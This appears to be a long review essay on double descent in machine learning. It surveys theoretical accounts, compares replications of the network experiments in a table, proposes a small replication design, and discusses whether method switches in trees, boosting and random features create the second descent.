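For neural networks, the evidence is experimental. Nakkiran and colleagues trained 5-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-100 for a million steps with different amounts of weight decay. With little or no weight decay, test error peaked as usual. With the best setting at each width, it fell almost steadily as width increased. No single setting was best at every width, so an experimenter who uses one value for all sizes may still see some of the peak.

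### Checking the mechanism elsewhere

If small singular values cause the peak, changing them should move it, even when the numbers of examples and parameters stay the same. Nakkiran and colleagues give an example with 30 features, 15 of which vary much more than the rest. Without a penalty, the test error peaks twice as examples are added, first at about 15 and then at 30. Counting parameters would predict only the peak at 30. The earlier one occurs when there are just enough examples to fit the 15 features that vary most.

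Jeffares and van der Schaar argue that an explanation of double descent is most useful if it also applies to other problems. The singular-value account does. Klishin, Kutz and Manohar (2026), in *Origins and mitigation of double descent in reduced order modeling*, studied how to reconstruct a map of sea-surface temperature from a few sensors. They described each map with 100 basic patterns and tried up to 200 sensors, so the sensors correspond to examples and the patterns to parameters.

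Klishin and colleagues varied the placement of the sensors, the measurement noise, whether the maps contained anything outside the 100 patterns, and regularisation. Without regularisation, the error often spiked at about 100 sensors, and with some settings it spiked with fewer. A spike required near-zero eigenvalues in the matrix that the reconstruction has to invert. It also required something for them to amplify, either noise or temperature variation that the patterns could not describe, which correspond to *s* and *B*. Regularisation removed the spike completely. They add that engineers often use exactly as many sensors as patterns, which is the worst choice.

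### When the largest model really is the best

Large neural networks predict well, unlike the over-parameterised models in the worked example. One likely reason is that the example assumes independent features, so each new feature adds a coefficient to estimate but provides no information about the others.

Hastie and colleagues also analyse a case where the features overlap. The label depends on a few hidden variables, and every feature is a noisy mixture of them. Each new feature is another measurement of the same variables, so adding features averages out the noise in the measurements. With 20 examples for each hidden variable, the test error kept falling past the threshold and was lowest for infinitely many features. The best ridge penalty for very large models shrank to zero, even when the labels contained noise, because the noise in the features already acts as a penalty.

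This model describes photographs better, since neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information, but it is still linear and uses features supplied in advance. The cases differ in whether the extra features add information that is useful for prediction, which a parameter count doesn't measure.

### How far does this carry to neural networks?

The link to neural networks is strongest when they are extremely wide. In some of these networks, training changes each parameter so little that the output is approximately a linear function of the changes. This is called lazy training. The network then behaves like a linear regression with features fixed at the start, and gradient descent picks the minimum-norm solution. Hastie and colleagues warn that ordinary networks learn their features during training, so they could behave quite differently.

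Normally distributed features are another simplification. *Shaping double descent in quantum extreme learning through model design* (2026) includes a new proof of double descent for them, but notes that such features often have little practical use in modern machine learning. The result applies more widely than that suggests, because Hastie and colleagues proved that features from a random layer of a neural network, with a suitable non-linear function, give the same limiting error as independent features.

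Wilson's explanation, which is meant to cover ordinary networks as well, relies on a soft inductive bias, a preference for some solutions that rules none out. The minimum-norm rule is one example, and Wilson's penalty on high powers in a polynomial is another. Past the threshold, this preference determines which of the exact fits training reaches. Wilson argues that simple solutions are "flat", meaning that small changes to the parameters barely affect the training error. Wilson also argues that these solutions take up a growing share of the good fits as a network gets larger, which makes training more likely to reach one.

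Wilson makes "simple" precise with an older theorem. With high probability, a model's test error exceeds its training error by at most an amount that depends on how far we can compress the model and on the number of training examples. With 50,000 images and 95% confidence, this limit is about 24 percentage points for a network that compresses to one kilobyte. For a network with a million uncompressed 32-bit parameters, it is about 1,500 points, which is useless. The parameter count does not enter the limit directly, so a large network can have a better guarantee than a small one if it compresses to a smaller size. One such calculation guaranteed an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of parameters.

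Wilson also tracks effective dimensionality, which is roughly the number of directions in parameter space that the data determine well. It is the sum of *h*/(*h* + α) over the eigenvalues *h* of a matrix describing the curvature of the training error, where α is a constant. In a ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, this quantity rose up to the threshold and then fell along with the test error. Wilson reports the same pattern for a linear model, but there the sum can fall only if something is rescaled as the model grows. If the existing features and α stay the same, adding a feature to a linear regression can never lower any of these eigenvalues. In the worked example above, test error improves because the weak directions become strong, and the number of directions that matter does not fall.

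Wilson's linear model is a favourable case for this account. Each of its features is the correct answer plus noise, which is an extreme form of the overlapping case, so adding features is bound to help. The main gap in the account, as Wilson acknowledges, is that it does not explain why larger networks end up with more compressible solutions. Experiments have found that they do, and the growing volume of flat solutions is a plausible reason, but Wilson calls the question open. The theorem also gives only an upper limit on test error, so it does not prove that there must be a peak.

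### The universal-compression account

Cheng and Spiegel ask which part of the test error produces the peak. They measure error as log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct label. This is also the length of the code needed to record the label using the model's predictions, so they can use results from data compression.

Their comparison is between one trained network and a Bayes predictor. The Bayes predictor averages the predictions of all possible parameter settings, with more weight on those that fit the data and were plausible beforehand. They prove that the trained network's excess log loss is at most the sum of four terms:

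- the change in error from replacing the true source of the data with the closest one the network can represent;
- the unavoidable cost of not knowing the right parameters, even for the best possible predictor;
- the extra cost of averaging with a less than ideal set of starting weights;
- the gap between the single trained network and the Bayes predictor.

The second term can only grow as the family of models gets richer, so it can't produce a second descent. Cheng and Spiegel suspect that the last term does. To test this, they trained 5-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with completely random labels, which makes the first term zero. Because there is nothing to learn, the best possible prediction gives each of the ten classes a probability of 0.1, for a log loss of 2.303.

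At width 14, near the threshold, networks trained in the usual way had an average loss of 8.659. That corresponds to giving the correct label a probability of about 1 in 5,800 and nearly all the rest to wrong labels. Cheng and Spiegel approximated the Bayes predictor by averaging predictions from ten points in each of eight training runs, with carefully scaled random noise added at each step. This approximation had a loss of 2.303, and its loss had no pronounced peak at any width. There was also no pronounced peak with 20% label noise.

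Ordinary averaging of predictions from separately trained networks also reduces the peak. With 20% label noise, averaging 32 or more networks removed the peak in classification error. With random labels, averaging 16 made the peak in log loss smaller but did not remove it.

This agrees with the linear case, where the Bayes predictor for normally distributed noise and coefficients is ridge regression with the penalty that Nakkiran and colleagues found to be best. In both settings, the peak comes from relying on a single model that has fit the noise, and a more conservative predictor built from the same model family avoids it.

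The evidence that this gap causes the peak in networks is strong for random labels and weaker elsewhere. With 20% label noise, the first term may also contribute to the peak. The four terms give only an upper limit on the error, and Cheng and Spiegel did not measure the last three directly or show that the limit is close to the real value. Their noisy training runs may not have settled into a true Bayes average, although longer runs changed the loss by less than 0.02.

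The account also does little to explain why the gap closes again in wider networks. In linear regression, we can calculate how quickly the singular values recover. Cheng and Spiegel have no comparable calculation for a deep network, so they can identify where the extra error is at the peak but not why widening the network removes it.

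## Does the curve reappear when others repeat the network experiments?

The curve usually reappears when experimenters deliberately mislabel some of the training data. With clean labels, the results are mixed, and most replications on handwritten digits found no peak.

### Who ran the repeats

Gamba, Englesson and colleagues (2022) ran the most thorough replication in *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation*. They trained CNNs and ResNet18s for 4,000 epochs at every width from 1 to 64, three times each, for a total of 192 runs per combination of dataset and architecture. The paper went through open review and the code is public. It is unclear whether the ResNet18s used batch normalisation (a step that rescales the numbers passing through a layer), because the main text describes them with it and the appendix describes them without it.

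Gu, Zheng and Aste repeated the experiments on digits and photographs for *Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent*, which grew out of a student project at University College London. They averaged each result over several runs but don't say how many.

Two groups repeated the experiment in 2026, but only as a side experiment. Karakasis and Sidiropoulos (2026), in *Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products*, study a different kind of model and include a sweep of network widths in an appendix. Kim, Sun and Liang (2026), in *Sublinearly Structured Deep Neural Networks Achieve Feature Learning Consistency for Compositional Functions*, use a sweep on 4,000 digits to illustrate a theory of how networks learn features. They also report the average error at each of 25 widths for a regression problem on simulated data, so we can check the shape of that curve.

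The other four repeats are by students or learners:

- Almeida (2022), in *Analyzing the Double-descent Curve in Deep Learning*, a master's dissertation from Lisbon, set out to reproduce the small trained network of Belkin and colleagues.
- josch14, in *Analyzing the Double Descent Phenomenon for FCNNs*, did the same for a project at the University of Ulm. FCNN stands for fully connected neural network.
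- stpn, in *Reproducing deep double descent*, wrote up an attempt at the ResNet18 experiment after two weeks of learning machine learning at the Recurse Center, a retreat for programmers.
- Enouen, in *Exploring the Double Descent Curve in Deep Neural Networks*, describes a project at Ohio State University on small artificial datasets.

These four repeats have had less scrutiny, but their details suggest that the experiments were actually run. Almeida's parameter counts of 16,705, 31,810 and 39,760 match networks with exactly 21, 40 and 50 hidden units. josch14 published the settings and logs of every experiment. stpn published code and lists three mistakes that took days to find, including wrong labels that the code calculated but did not apply properly. Another of the three was a first layer that shrank the small photographs too much. stpn fixed it only after looking at the reference code,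 so that repeat is not fully independent.

In the table, "both" means that test error rose to a peak and then recovered.

| Repeat | Data and network | Sizes tried | Epochs | Label noise | Runs per size | Peak and recovery? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamba and colleagues | CIFAR-10, CNN and ResNet18 | Widths 1–64 | 4,000 | 20% | 3 | Both |
| Gamba and colleagues | CIFAR-100, CNN | Widths 1–64 | 4,000 | 0% | 3 | Both |
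| Gu and colleagues | 4,000 digits, one hidden layer | 1–1,000 units | 4,000 | 0% | Several | No peak, error fell throughout |
| Gu and colleagues | 4,000 digits, one hidden layer | 1–1,000 units | 4,000 | 10%, 20% | Several | Both |
| Gu and colleagues | CIFAR-10, CNN and ResNet18 | Widths 1–64 | 200 | 0%, 10%, 20% | Several | Both, at every noise level |
| Karakasis and Sidiropoulos | 100 to 60,000 digits, one hidden layer | 2–10,000 units | Until convergence or zero training error | 0% | Not stated | No peak, error fell throughout |
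| Kim, Sun and Liang | 4,000 digits, one hidden layer | Up to at least 5,000 units | 4,000 | 0% | Not stated | Both, then a further rise in the widest networks |
| Kim, Sun and Liang | 500 simulated examples, one hidden layer | 25 widths, 2–1,000 units | 12,000 | Random noise in every label | 5 | Both |
| Almeida, fresh starts | 4,200 digits, one hidden layer | About 20 widths | 6,000 | 0% | Not stated | No peak, error fell, then levelled off |
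| Almeida, reused weights | 4,200 digits, one hidden layer | About 20 widths | Up to 6,000 | 0% | Not stated | Both, wherever reuse stopped |
| josch14 | 4,000 digits, one hidden layer | 58 widths, 2–150 units | 6,000 | 0%, 10%, 20% | 5 | Both, with added noise |
| stpn | CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 7 widths, 1–64 | 4,000 | 0% | Probably 1 | No peak |
| stpn | CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 7 widths, 1–64 | 4,000 | 10%, 20% | Probably 1 | Both |
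| Enouen | Small artificial datasets, various depths | A grid of depths and widths | Not stated | None mentioned | Not stated | Unclear |

### Digits and photographs

On 4,000 clean digits, Gu and colleagues saw training error approach zero at about 15 hidden units. Test error changed slope there but kept falling. When they randomized 10% or 20% of the labels, test error peaked around the threshold. josch14 also needed label noise to make the peak apparent, even with much more closely spaced widths.

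The result from Karakasis and Sidiropoulos fits this pattern, since they used clean digits and saw only a decline. Their claim about the threshold is harder to believe. They report that ten hidden units or fewer were enough to fit every training set perfectly, including all 60,000 digits. A ten-unit network has 7,960 parameters, so it would have to fit about 7.5 digits per parameter, while the 15-unit network of Gu and colleagues fit about 0.34. Ten units could plausibly fit the smallest set of 100 digits, but the claim for the full set needs checking.

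Only Kim, Sun and Liang report a second descent on clean digits, between 50 and 1,000 units. Almeida found none in freshly initialized networks with nearly the same settings, including the squared-error loss, momentum and initial learning rate. Almeida used larger batches and lowered the learning rate during training. Either difference could matter, but neither group tested this.

Results differ on whether the peak appears on CIFAR-10 without added label noise. Gu and colleagues found one with both CNNs and ResNet18s, and suggest that CIFAR-10 already contains more labelling mistakes than MNIST. But stpn found no peak with ResNet18s on the same dataset, and neither had Nakkiran and colleagues, so existing mistakes can't be the whole explanation. Data augmentation seems a better explanation, because stpn and Nakkiran and colleagues trained their ResNet18s on shifted and mirrored copies of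 the images, and Gu and colleagues did not. Nakkiran and colleagues also found a peak without added noise in a CNN trained without augmentation. However, the optimiser and the length of training differed too, so this is still a guess.

On CIFAR-100 there is no such disagreement. Gamba and colleagues found a peak with the labels as supplied, which agrees with the original result.

The ResNet18s that Gamba and colleagues trained on noisy CIFAR-10 also cast doubt on whether the peak sits exactly at the threshold. Training error first reached zero at width 18, but test error peaked at a smaller width. The researchers suspect that changing the width gives too little control over model size. The definition of the threshold may also contribute, since the tolerance that Nakkiran and colleagues used would place it where training error falls to 10% rather than zero.

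### The curve repeats better than its explanations

Two of the groups also studied how large networks handle wrong labels. For each mislabelled training image, Gu and colleagues found the correctly labelled images that the network represented most similarly, and checked whether most of them belonged to the image's true class. For digits, most did for about 70% of mislabelled images near the peak and for nearly all of them in the largest networks. They proposed that large networks isolate each wrong label among correct ones, which limits the damage.

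In the ResNet18s, however, the same figure fell to zero at the threshold and stayed there, yet test error still recovered. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that this contradicts their hypothesis.

Gamba and colleagues measured how sharply the loss changes when a training image changes slightly. This sharpness peaked near the threshold and then dropped. Large networks gave the wrong label to a broad region around each mislabelled image.

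To see where the recovery comes from, they corrupted 80% of the labels in 20 of CIFAR-100's classes and left the other 80 classes alone. Test error showed double descent on the untouched classes but not on the corrupted ones. When they corrupted every label in CIFAR-10, sharpness again rose and then fell as the networks grew, though the networks' predictions were no better than chance. Smoothness therefore helps only when most nearby labels are right.

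### A peak that moves with the method

Almeida got a clear double descent curve on clean digits by reusing weights as Belkin and colleagues did, starting each network below the threshold from the trained weights of a smaller one. Almeida changed the size at which this reuse stopped, first to 21 hidden units, then to 40 and 50. The peak moved with it each time, although the data and the architecture stayed the same.

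The peak disappeared when the network at each size started from fresh weights, and neither using five hidden layers instead of one nor changing the loss function brought it back. When each network reused the previous one's weights, test loss kept rising and there was no second descent. The overall size of the weights also grew as long as reuse continued and dropped sharply once it stopped, which suggests that each network started with the previous one's overfitting and added to it.

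This is good evidence that weight reuse can produce the whole curve on clean digits. Almeida also attributes the original small-network result to weight reuse, which seems likely, though the dissertation reports no repeated runs and uses a slightly different sample of digits. Weight reuse does not explain double descent in general. josch14 found the peak without it when the labels were noisy, and the CNNs of Gamba and colleagues started from fresh random weights.

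### Why a peak can go missing

Missing label noise is the best-supported reason. Gu and colleagues, josch14 and stpn each varied only the noise, and the peak became clearer or appeared for the first time. *Reduction of Variance-related Error through Ensembling* (2022) likewise says that strong enough label noise can bring out the peak in deep networks without regularisation. For the peak during training, *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) reports that no peak occurs below a critical noise level, both in a solvable model and in experiments. However, the CIFAR-100 result shows that the peak can appear without label noise as networks grow.

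Poor training can also hide the curve. In Enouen's early runs, larger networks had higher training loss than smaller ones, which should not happen with proper training because larger networks can represent more. Some runs also failed numerically. Switching to squared error put the training losses in a more sensible order, and a learning rate that decreased over time lowered them further. Enouen then saw what looked like the beginning of a second descent, but calls none of the results strongly conclusive. The project shows that poor optimisation can distort the pattern, but it is weaker evidence that better optimisation restores it.

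The curve can reappear with much shorter training. Gu and colleagues found both the peak and the recovery on CIFAR-10 after 200 epochs, or about 78,000 steps, less than a sixth of the 500,000 steps that Nakkiran and colleagues trained their CNNs for.

Kim, Sun and Liang report a more puzzling example, in which the recovery did not appear. Their widest networks on digits had large test errors, a rise they call "double ascent". They had used a learning rate of 0.01 for networks with up to 2,000 hidden units and 0.001 for larger ones. To investigate, they retrained a network with 5,000 units. At the lower rate, its test loss was 0.523 after 4,000 epochs, 0.515 after 40,000 and still 0.497 after 100,000. At the higher rate, it fell to 0.048 within 4,000 epochs.

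Training for 25 times as long barely helped, whereas the higher learning rate cut test loss by about nine-tenths. All four runs fitted the training data, so the problem was not visible in the training loss. The "double ascent" therefore seems to result from the lower learning rate. Something similar may have happened in their regression problem with four hidden layers, where they cut the rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 for the widest network to keep training stable. Its test error was 3.83, compared with 3.12 for the next-widest network.

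Kim, Sun and Liang attribute the difference to the features that the first layer learns. To support this, they froze the first layer at random values in networks with 4,000 to 8,000 units and trained only the second. These networks fitted the digits perfectly but had very large test errors. However, the largest models of Belkin and colleagues did well with a frozen first layer. One likely reason is that Kim, Sun and Liang also started the second layer at random values. Gradient descent doesn't change any part of those values that the training examples don't constrain, so it doesn't reach the minimum-norm solution. The narrowest of these networks also had one unit per training example, which is exactly where the random-feature peak occurs.

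Testing too few network sizes can hide a peak in test error. In the regression problem with one hidden layer, average test error was 10.8 at 2 units, 3.8 at 16, 5.0 at 175 and 3.3 at 1,000. Someone who tried only 2, 16 and 1,000 units would have missed the rise at 175 and reported steady improvement. With two hidden layers, training error fell from 0.35 at 16 units to zero at 50, and test error showed only a slight bump. No width between 16 and 50 was tried, so a taller peak there could have been missed.

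But we know of no published null result that finer spacing reversed. josch14 tried every even width up to 40 and every width from 40 to 60, and still needed noise to bring out the peak on digits. A coarse grid can also reveal a broad peak. stpn doubled the width each time and, with 10% noise, still found that widths 8 and 16 did worse than width 4, while widths 32 and 64 did better than all three.

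The explanation that experiments used too few seeds is mostly conjecture. A seed fixes the random choices in a run, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. *Exploration of Deep Double Descent through Ensemble Formation*, from INI, a neural computation institute at Ruhr University Bochum, finds the peak in the variance part of the error, so results should vary most between seeds at the peak.

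In the regression results, the standard deviation over five runs was 0.95 at 175 units and 0.50 at 16, while the averages differed by 1.25. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, a single run at each width would rank the two widths incorrectly about one time in eight. In a separate experiment on the same problem, Kim, Sun and Liang report a test error of 7.9 at 100 units, compared with the five-run average of 4.95 at that width. One seed could easily exaggerate or miss a peak, but no study here shows a missing peak that returned when more seeds were added.

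### The smallest fair test

A test could avoid many of these problems with little computing power. It could use 4,000 MNIST digits and a network with one hidden layer, since josch14's instructions for such networks don't require a graphics processor. josch14's design is nearly sufficient, but it stops at 150 units.

- Try about 20 widths from 2 to 1,000 units, with at least half of them between 10 and 80. The clean threshold was near 15 units for Gu and colleagues, the rule of Belkin and colleagues puts it at about 50, and label noise moves it upwards. If the first sweep puts the threshold elsewhere, add widths there.
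- Run every width with clean labels and with 20% of labels wrong. Replace each chosen label with one from a different class, keep the wrong labels the same throughout training and leave the test labels clean.
- Give every network a fresh random start, the same learning rate and 4,000 epochs, with no weight decay, dropout or augmentation. Use the test error at the end of training, not the best value along the way. Repeat the largest width at a few other learning rates. If its test error changes a lot, choose one rate and rerun all the widths with it.
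- Use one seed for the full sweep, then five new seeds for the comparison. Each new seed should also draw new digits and new wrong labels, and all widths should share them. Average the test errors of the networks, not their predictions, because averaging predictions can remove the peak.

The first sweep takes 40 runs. From the noisy half, we would pick the best width below the threshold, the worst width near it and the largest width. Training these three with the five new seeds at both noise levels adds 30 runs, and the learning-rate checks add a few more. We would choose the widths before the final runs because the highest of 20 noisy results will often look like a peak by luck.

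The claim would pass if average test error at the middle width exceeded the average at each of the other two widths by at least 2.1 standard errors of the paired difference, the usual one-sided 5% standard for five pairs. Five seeds might miss a small peak, so a narrow failure would require more seeds. The test would be invalid if the widest networks had not fitted their noisy labels, because then none of them would have crossed the threshold.

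A clear failure to reproduce the curve with noisy labels would contradict the findings of both Gu and colleagues and josch14. The hypothesis of Nakkiran and colleagues allows for a steady decline with clean labels. stpn's sweep of seven widths and three noise levels on photographs took about 20 hours on a rented graphics processor, so running it with five seeds would take about 100 hours.

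## Did changes of method along the size axis create the second descent?

Almeida moved the peak in a small network by changing the size at which weight reuse stopped. A year later, Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, took a similar approach to simpler models. They reproduced the curves from Belkin and colleagues' tree, boosting and random-feature experiments, using 10,000 images of digits. They argue that in all three experiments the method of adding parameters changes exactly at the peak, and that this change causes the second descent. They deliberately excluded deep networks, so the claim needs separate evidence for them.

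### Leaves first, then trees

A decision tree trained on *n* examples can have at most *n* leaves, and it often stops growing sooner because the examples in each leaf already share a label. About 2,000 leaves, for example, are enough to fit 10,000 clean digits. Because a single tree cannot keep growing, Belkin and colleagues switched from adding leaves to adding trees.

Curth and colleagues varied the number of leaves per tree and the number of trees separately. With the number of trees fixed, test error followed a U or levelled off as the trees gained leaves. Adding trees with the number of leaves fixed lowered the error or left it about the same. A second descent appeared only when they joined the curve for a growing single tree to the curve for a growing forest.

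Starting to add trees earlier could also move the peak or remove it. In some of these runs, the error fell a second time even though the forest never fitted its training data exactly. Crossing the interpolation threshold therefore can't be what causes the second descent in forests.

Others had already objected to the forest curve. *To Bag is to Prune* (2020) attributes the falling error to averaging, a form of regularisation, rather than to extra complexity. Buschjäger and Morik (2021), in *There is no Double-Descent in Random Forests*, fixed the number of trees at 256 and raised the maximum number of leaves per tree from 2 to 16,384. Test error fell steadily on every dataset but one, which showed signs of slight overfitting.

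The original curve is easy to reproduce if we add leaves first and trees afterwards. Cheng and Spiegel reproduced it in 2026, with clean labels and with random ones. They measured log loss, which makes the peak look especially tall because a fully grown tree assigns all its probability to one class. They replaced the resulting zeros with 10⁻¹², so a wrong answer has a loss of 27.6, compared with 2.3 for spreading the probability evenly over ten digits. If a second tree gets the digit right, the average of the two gives it a probability of 0.5, and the loss drops to 0.7.

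In *Evaluating Double Descent in Machine Learning*, Comesaña Cimadevila (2025) varied the number of leaves per tree and the number of trees separately, using models that predict from genetic data whether tuberculosis bacteria resist the drug isoniazid. The data came from 500 bacterial samples, half of them resistant. With a single tree, squared error fell from 0.137 at 2 leaves to 0.107 at 20, then rose to 0.194 at 500. With 100 leaves per tree, going from one tree to 50 lowered the error from 0.136 to 0.097. Double descent appeared only when the leaves increased first and the trees afterwards.

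This agrees with Curth and colleagues, but the study has problems:

- A single tree with 500 leaves has an error of 0.194 in one experiment and 0.145 in another, and all the runs used one fixed random seed.
- The data table has 765,413 rows, roughly one for each genetic variant in each sample. Comesaña Cimadevila does not state whether the split into training and test data kept each sample's rows together. If it didn't, the test was too easy.
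- A check on artificial data added noise with a variance of 1 to the labels, yet the boosted models have squared errors between about 0.05 and 0.15. No model can average less than 1 there unless someone rescaled the labels.

The study adds little to what the digit experiments had already established.

### A boosting peak without a switch

The original boosting experiment also switched methods, from adding trees to averaging separately boosted models. As in forests, Curth and colleagues found that each kind of growth on its own produced a U-shaped error curve or a declining one, and that the second descent began at the switch.

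That explains the original curve, but it leaves open whether boosting can have a second descent without a switch. In *Double Descent in Gradient Boosting Decision Trees via Split-Candidate Scaling*, Kanoh (2026) found one by varying only the number of thresholds at which trees can split a numerical feature such as income. Popular boosting programs choose a limited number of these thresholds in advance rather than considering every possible one. With more thresholds, the trees can divide the data more finely, although no tree gets deeper and the number of trees stays the same.

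Kanoh kept the trees two splits deep and ran a million rounds of boosting on 1,000 examples of Californian house prices. As the number of thresholds grew, test error rose to a peak and fell again in the widely used programs XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost.

We can estimate where the peak should be. The data have eight features, and a tree of depth two can combine thresholds from at most two of them. If *M* thresholds are spread evenly over the features, the trees can produce at most about

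1 + *M* + 28(*M*/8)²

independent patterns, where 28 is the number of pairs of features. This reaches 1,000, the number of training examples, at about 47 thresholds, and the peak was close to that point. As Kanoh predicted, deeper trees moved it to fewer thresholds and more training data moved it to more. Label noise made it taller and left it in roughly the same place. Near the peak, a matrix describing how such trees group the training examples had very small positive eigenvalues, the same warning sign as in linear regression.

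Kanoh also tested 18 datasets from a standard benchmark, leaving most of CatBoost's settings at their defaults. Error rose and then fell in all of them. The effects were large, with a median rise of 0.40 and a median fall of 0.46 standard deviations of the quantity being predicted. But a million rounds is far more than most users would run, and error had no clear peak early in training.

A random forest's error fell steadily over the same range of thresholds, so finer thresholds are not enough to produce a peak. A peak seems to require a method that, like boosting, keeps correcting its remaining errors until it fits the training labels.

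### Fitted components and excess features

The change of method is less obvious in the random-feature experiment, because Belkin and colleagues only added features. Curth and colleagues found it in the minimum-norm solution. They proved that when there are more features than examples, this solution makes the same predictions as a two-step method. The first step ignores the labels and compresses the features into *n* combinations, called principal components. The second fits an ordinary regression with one coefficient for each component.

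They therefore divided the features into two groups. The regression fits one coefficient per component, and any excess features only help build better components. With 10,000 digits, 8,000 features give 8,000 components and no excess features, while 15,000 features give 10,000 components and 5,000 excess features. On this view, the number of fitted coefficients stops growing at the interpolation threshold.

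Test error followed a U-shaped curve when Curth and colleagues varied the number of components and kept the number of excess features fixed, but it fell when they kept the components fixed and added excess features. They could move or remove the peak by stopping at fewer than 10,000 components and adding excess features from there. They also produced several peaks, some beyond 10,000 features, by alternating between the two kinds of growth, while the training error kept falling.

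The case for a change of method is weaker here than for forests. Below the threshold, only one set of coefficients minimises the training error, so it is also the one with minimum norm. The minimum-norm rule therefore applies to both halves of the curve, and nobody has to decide what to add next. Curth and colleagues had to discard components to move the peak.

The singular-value account predicts the same result, because the discarded components are the directions with the smallest singular values, where noise does the most damage. Curth and colleagues also found that excess features raise those small values. They describe their account as complementary to the linear theory, which seems right. Their account redescribes the second descent in random features but gives no reason to think the descent is an artefact.

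We could probably divide Kanoh's thresholds in a similar way. Up to a point, new thresholds let the trees distinguish more training examples. After that, they mainly strengthen distinctions the trees could already make weakly.

### The effective number of parameters

Curth and colleagues also wanted a single measure of complexity that would cover all three kinds of model. In each of them, the prediction for an input *x* is a weighted sum of the training labels:

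*f*(*x*) = *s*₁(*x*)*y*₁ + … + *s*ₙ(*x*)*y*ₙ.

Statisticians call such a model a smoother. For any set of *m* inputs, Curth and colleagues define its effective number of parameters as

*p*ₑ = (*n*/*m*) Σⱼ ‖*s*(*x*ⱼ)‖², with *j* running from 1 to *m*.

Here ‖*s*(*x*ⱼ)‖² is the sum of the squared weights for input *x*ⱼ. The number is high when predictions depend heavily on a few labels and low when the weight is spread over many. For ordinary linear regression evaluated on its training inputs, it equals the number of coefficients.

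The simplest example is *k* nearest neighbours, which predicts the average label of the *k* most similar training examples. Each of those examples has a weight of 1/*k*, and all the others have a weight of zero. The squared weights add up to *k* × 1/*k*² = 1/*k*, so the effective number is *n*/*k*. With 10,000 digits, the effective number is 10,000 for one neighbour and 1,000 for ten. If every digit counts as a neighbour, the model always predicts the overall average, and the effective number is 1.

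The same arithmetic applies to forests. Suppose every leaf of each tree holds one training example. A single tree then gives all its weight to one example, so its effective number is 10,000. If we average 20 trees and each gives its weight to a different example for a new digit, the weights are 1/20 and the effective number drops to 500. If all 20 give their weight to the same example, it stays at 10,000. Real forests fall between these two cases.

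Evaluating the measure on new inputs is important because, if the new digit were a training example, every tree would put it in its own leaf and the effective number would be 10,000 however many trees there were. Older versions of the measure used only training inputs, so they could not detect the effect of averaging.

### Folding the curve back into a U

Curth and colleagues calculated the effective number of parameters on unseen digits, for the task of telling zeros from other digits. It never rose after the method of adding parameters changed. When they plotted test error against it, the points from the second descent folded back to the left, and all three curves became roughly U-shaped.

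We can check this with the earlier linear example, which has 100 training examples and up to 1,000 features. Label noise adds its variance times ‖*s*(*x*)‖² to the expected error, so we can calculate the effective number from the error formula. With *p* features, it is 100*p*/(99 − *p*) below the threshold and 10,000/(*p* − 101) above it. The table lists the models in order of this number.

| Features used | Effective number | Error, signal spread evenly | Error, signal in the first 20 |
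|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 11 | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| 20 | 25 | 1.54 | 0.31 |
| 200 | 101 | 2.21 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 102 | 2.42 | 0.51 |
| 90 | 1,000 | 12.8 | 2.75 |
| 110 | 1,111 | 13.8 | 3.12 |

When the signal is spread evenly, the errors form a U. The model with 1,000 features is at the bottom of the U and counts as simpler than the model with 20. The effective number of parameters can also exceed the number of examples, because regression weights can be large and negative.

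When the signal is in the first 20 features, the models with 50 and 200 features have almost the same effective number, but the larger one has about twice the error because it recovers only half of the signal. The effective number therefore does not determine test error on its own. In the digit experiments, too, adding trees or excess features reduced the effective number but also lowered the whole U-shaped curve.

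The distinction between old and new inputs may also help explain why statisticians didn't notice double descent earlier. Much of their early work kept the inputs fixed and measured how well a model predicted new noisy labels for them. A model that interpolates its training data predicts the old label for each input exactly. All such models therefore make the same predictions for those inputs, with an expected squared error of twice the noise variance, so no second descent is possible past the threshold in that setting.

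Curth and colleagues also suggest using the effective number of parameters to choose between models. They compared boosted models that all fitted the training data almost perfectly but had different learning rates and tree sizes. Models with a lower effective number of parameters on the test inputs tended to have lower test error, though the researchers call this evidence anecdotal. The calculation doesn't need test labels, so it could help when labelled data are scarce.

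### Does the measure rule out double descent in advance?

Allerbo and Schön (2026), in *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity*, object that the effective number is too close to test error itself. They prove that if the labels are pure noise with variance σ², the expected test error of a linear smoother is

σ²(1 + *p*ₑ/*n*).

This is a straight line when plotted against *p*ₑ, so there can't be a second descent. In a similar case from the table above, the 90-feature model that includes all the signal has an error of 0.25 × (1 + 1,000/100) = 2.75, which depends only on the noise and the effective number.

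Allerbo and Schön conclude that double descent never occurs under this measure, "by construction". That goes a little further than their proof, which does not cover error from missed signal, and the models with 50 and 200 features show that this error can be large. But the objection is mostly right about the peak. In linear regression, the peak consists of amplified noise, and the effective number measures how strongly a model amplifies noise, so the peak would probably disappear if error were plotted against that number.

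The folded curves are therefore better read as an explanation of the peak than as evidence that it never existed. In this example, choosing 1,000 features over 90 still gives a much lower error, however we label the horizontal axis.

### Weight reuse in the first network experiment

Belkin and colleagues did change their method at the threshold in their experiment with a small trained network. They reused weights from a smaller network only for networks below the threshold. This reuse made the training error fall steadily with size.

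Two other settings changed at the same point. Training could stop early only for the smaller networks, and their step size shrank by 10% every 500 epochs, while the larger ones kept a constant step size. A change in test error there could have come from size or from any of these differences.

Allerbo and Schön repeated the experiment with 1,000 digits shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels and averaged ten runs. They kept the switch in starting weights and put it at 10,000 parameters, or about 133 hidden units. The second descent began exactly there, and they say it may well be an artefact of the switch. Their result suggests this but doesn't establish it, because 10,000 parameters is also the predicted threshold, where the peak should be even without a switch, and they report no digit runs without one.

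Belkin and colleagues had already run a control experiment in which they started every network from random weights, whatever its size. The results varied much more and the training error no longer fell steadily, but the researchers describe the double-descent shape as "still clearly discernible". They don't say whether the step size and stopping rule still changed at the threshold in this control. If those did change, the control ruled out weight reuse as the cause of the second descent, but not other changes of method.

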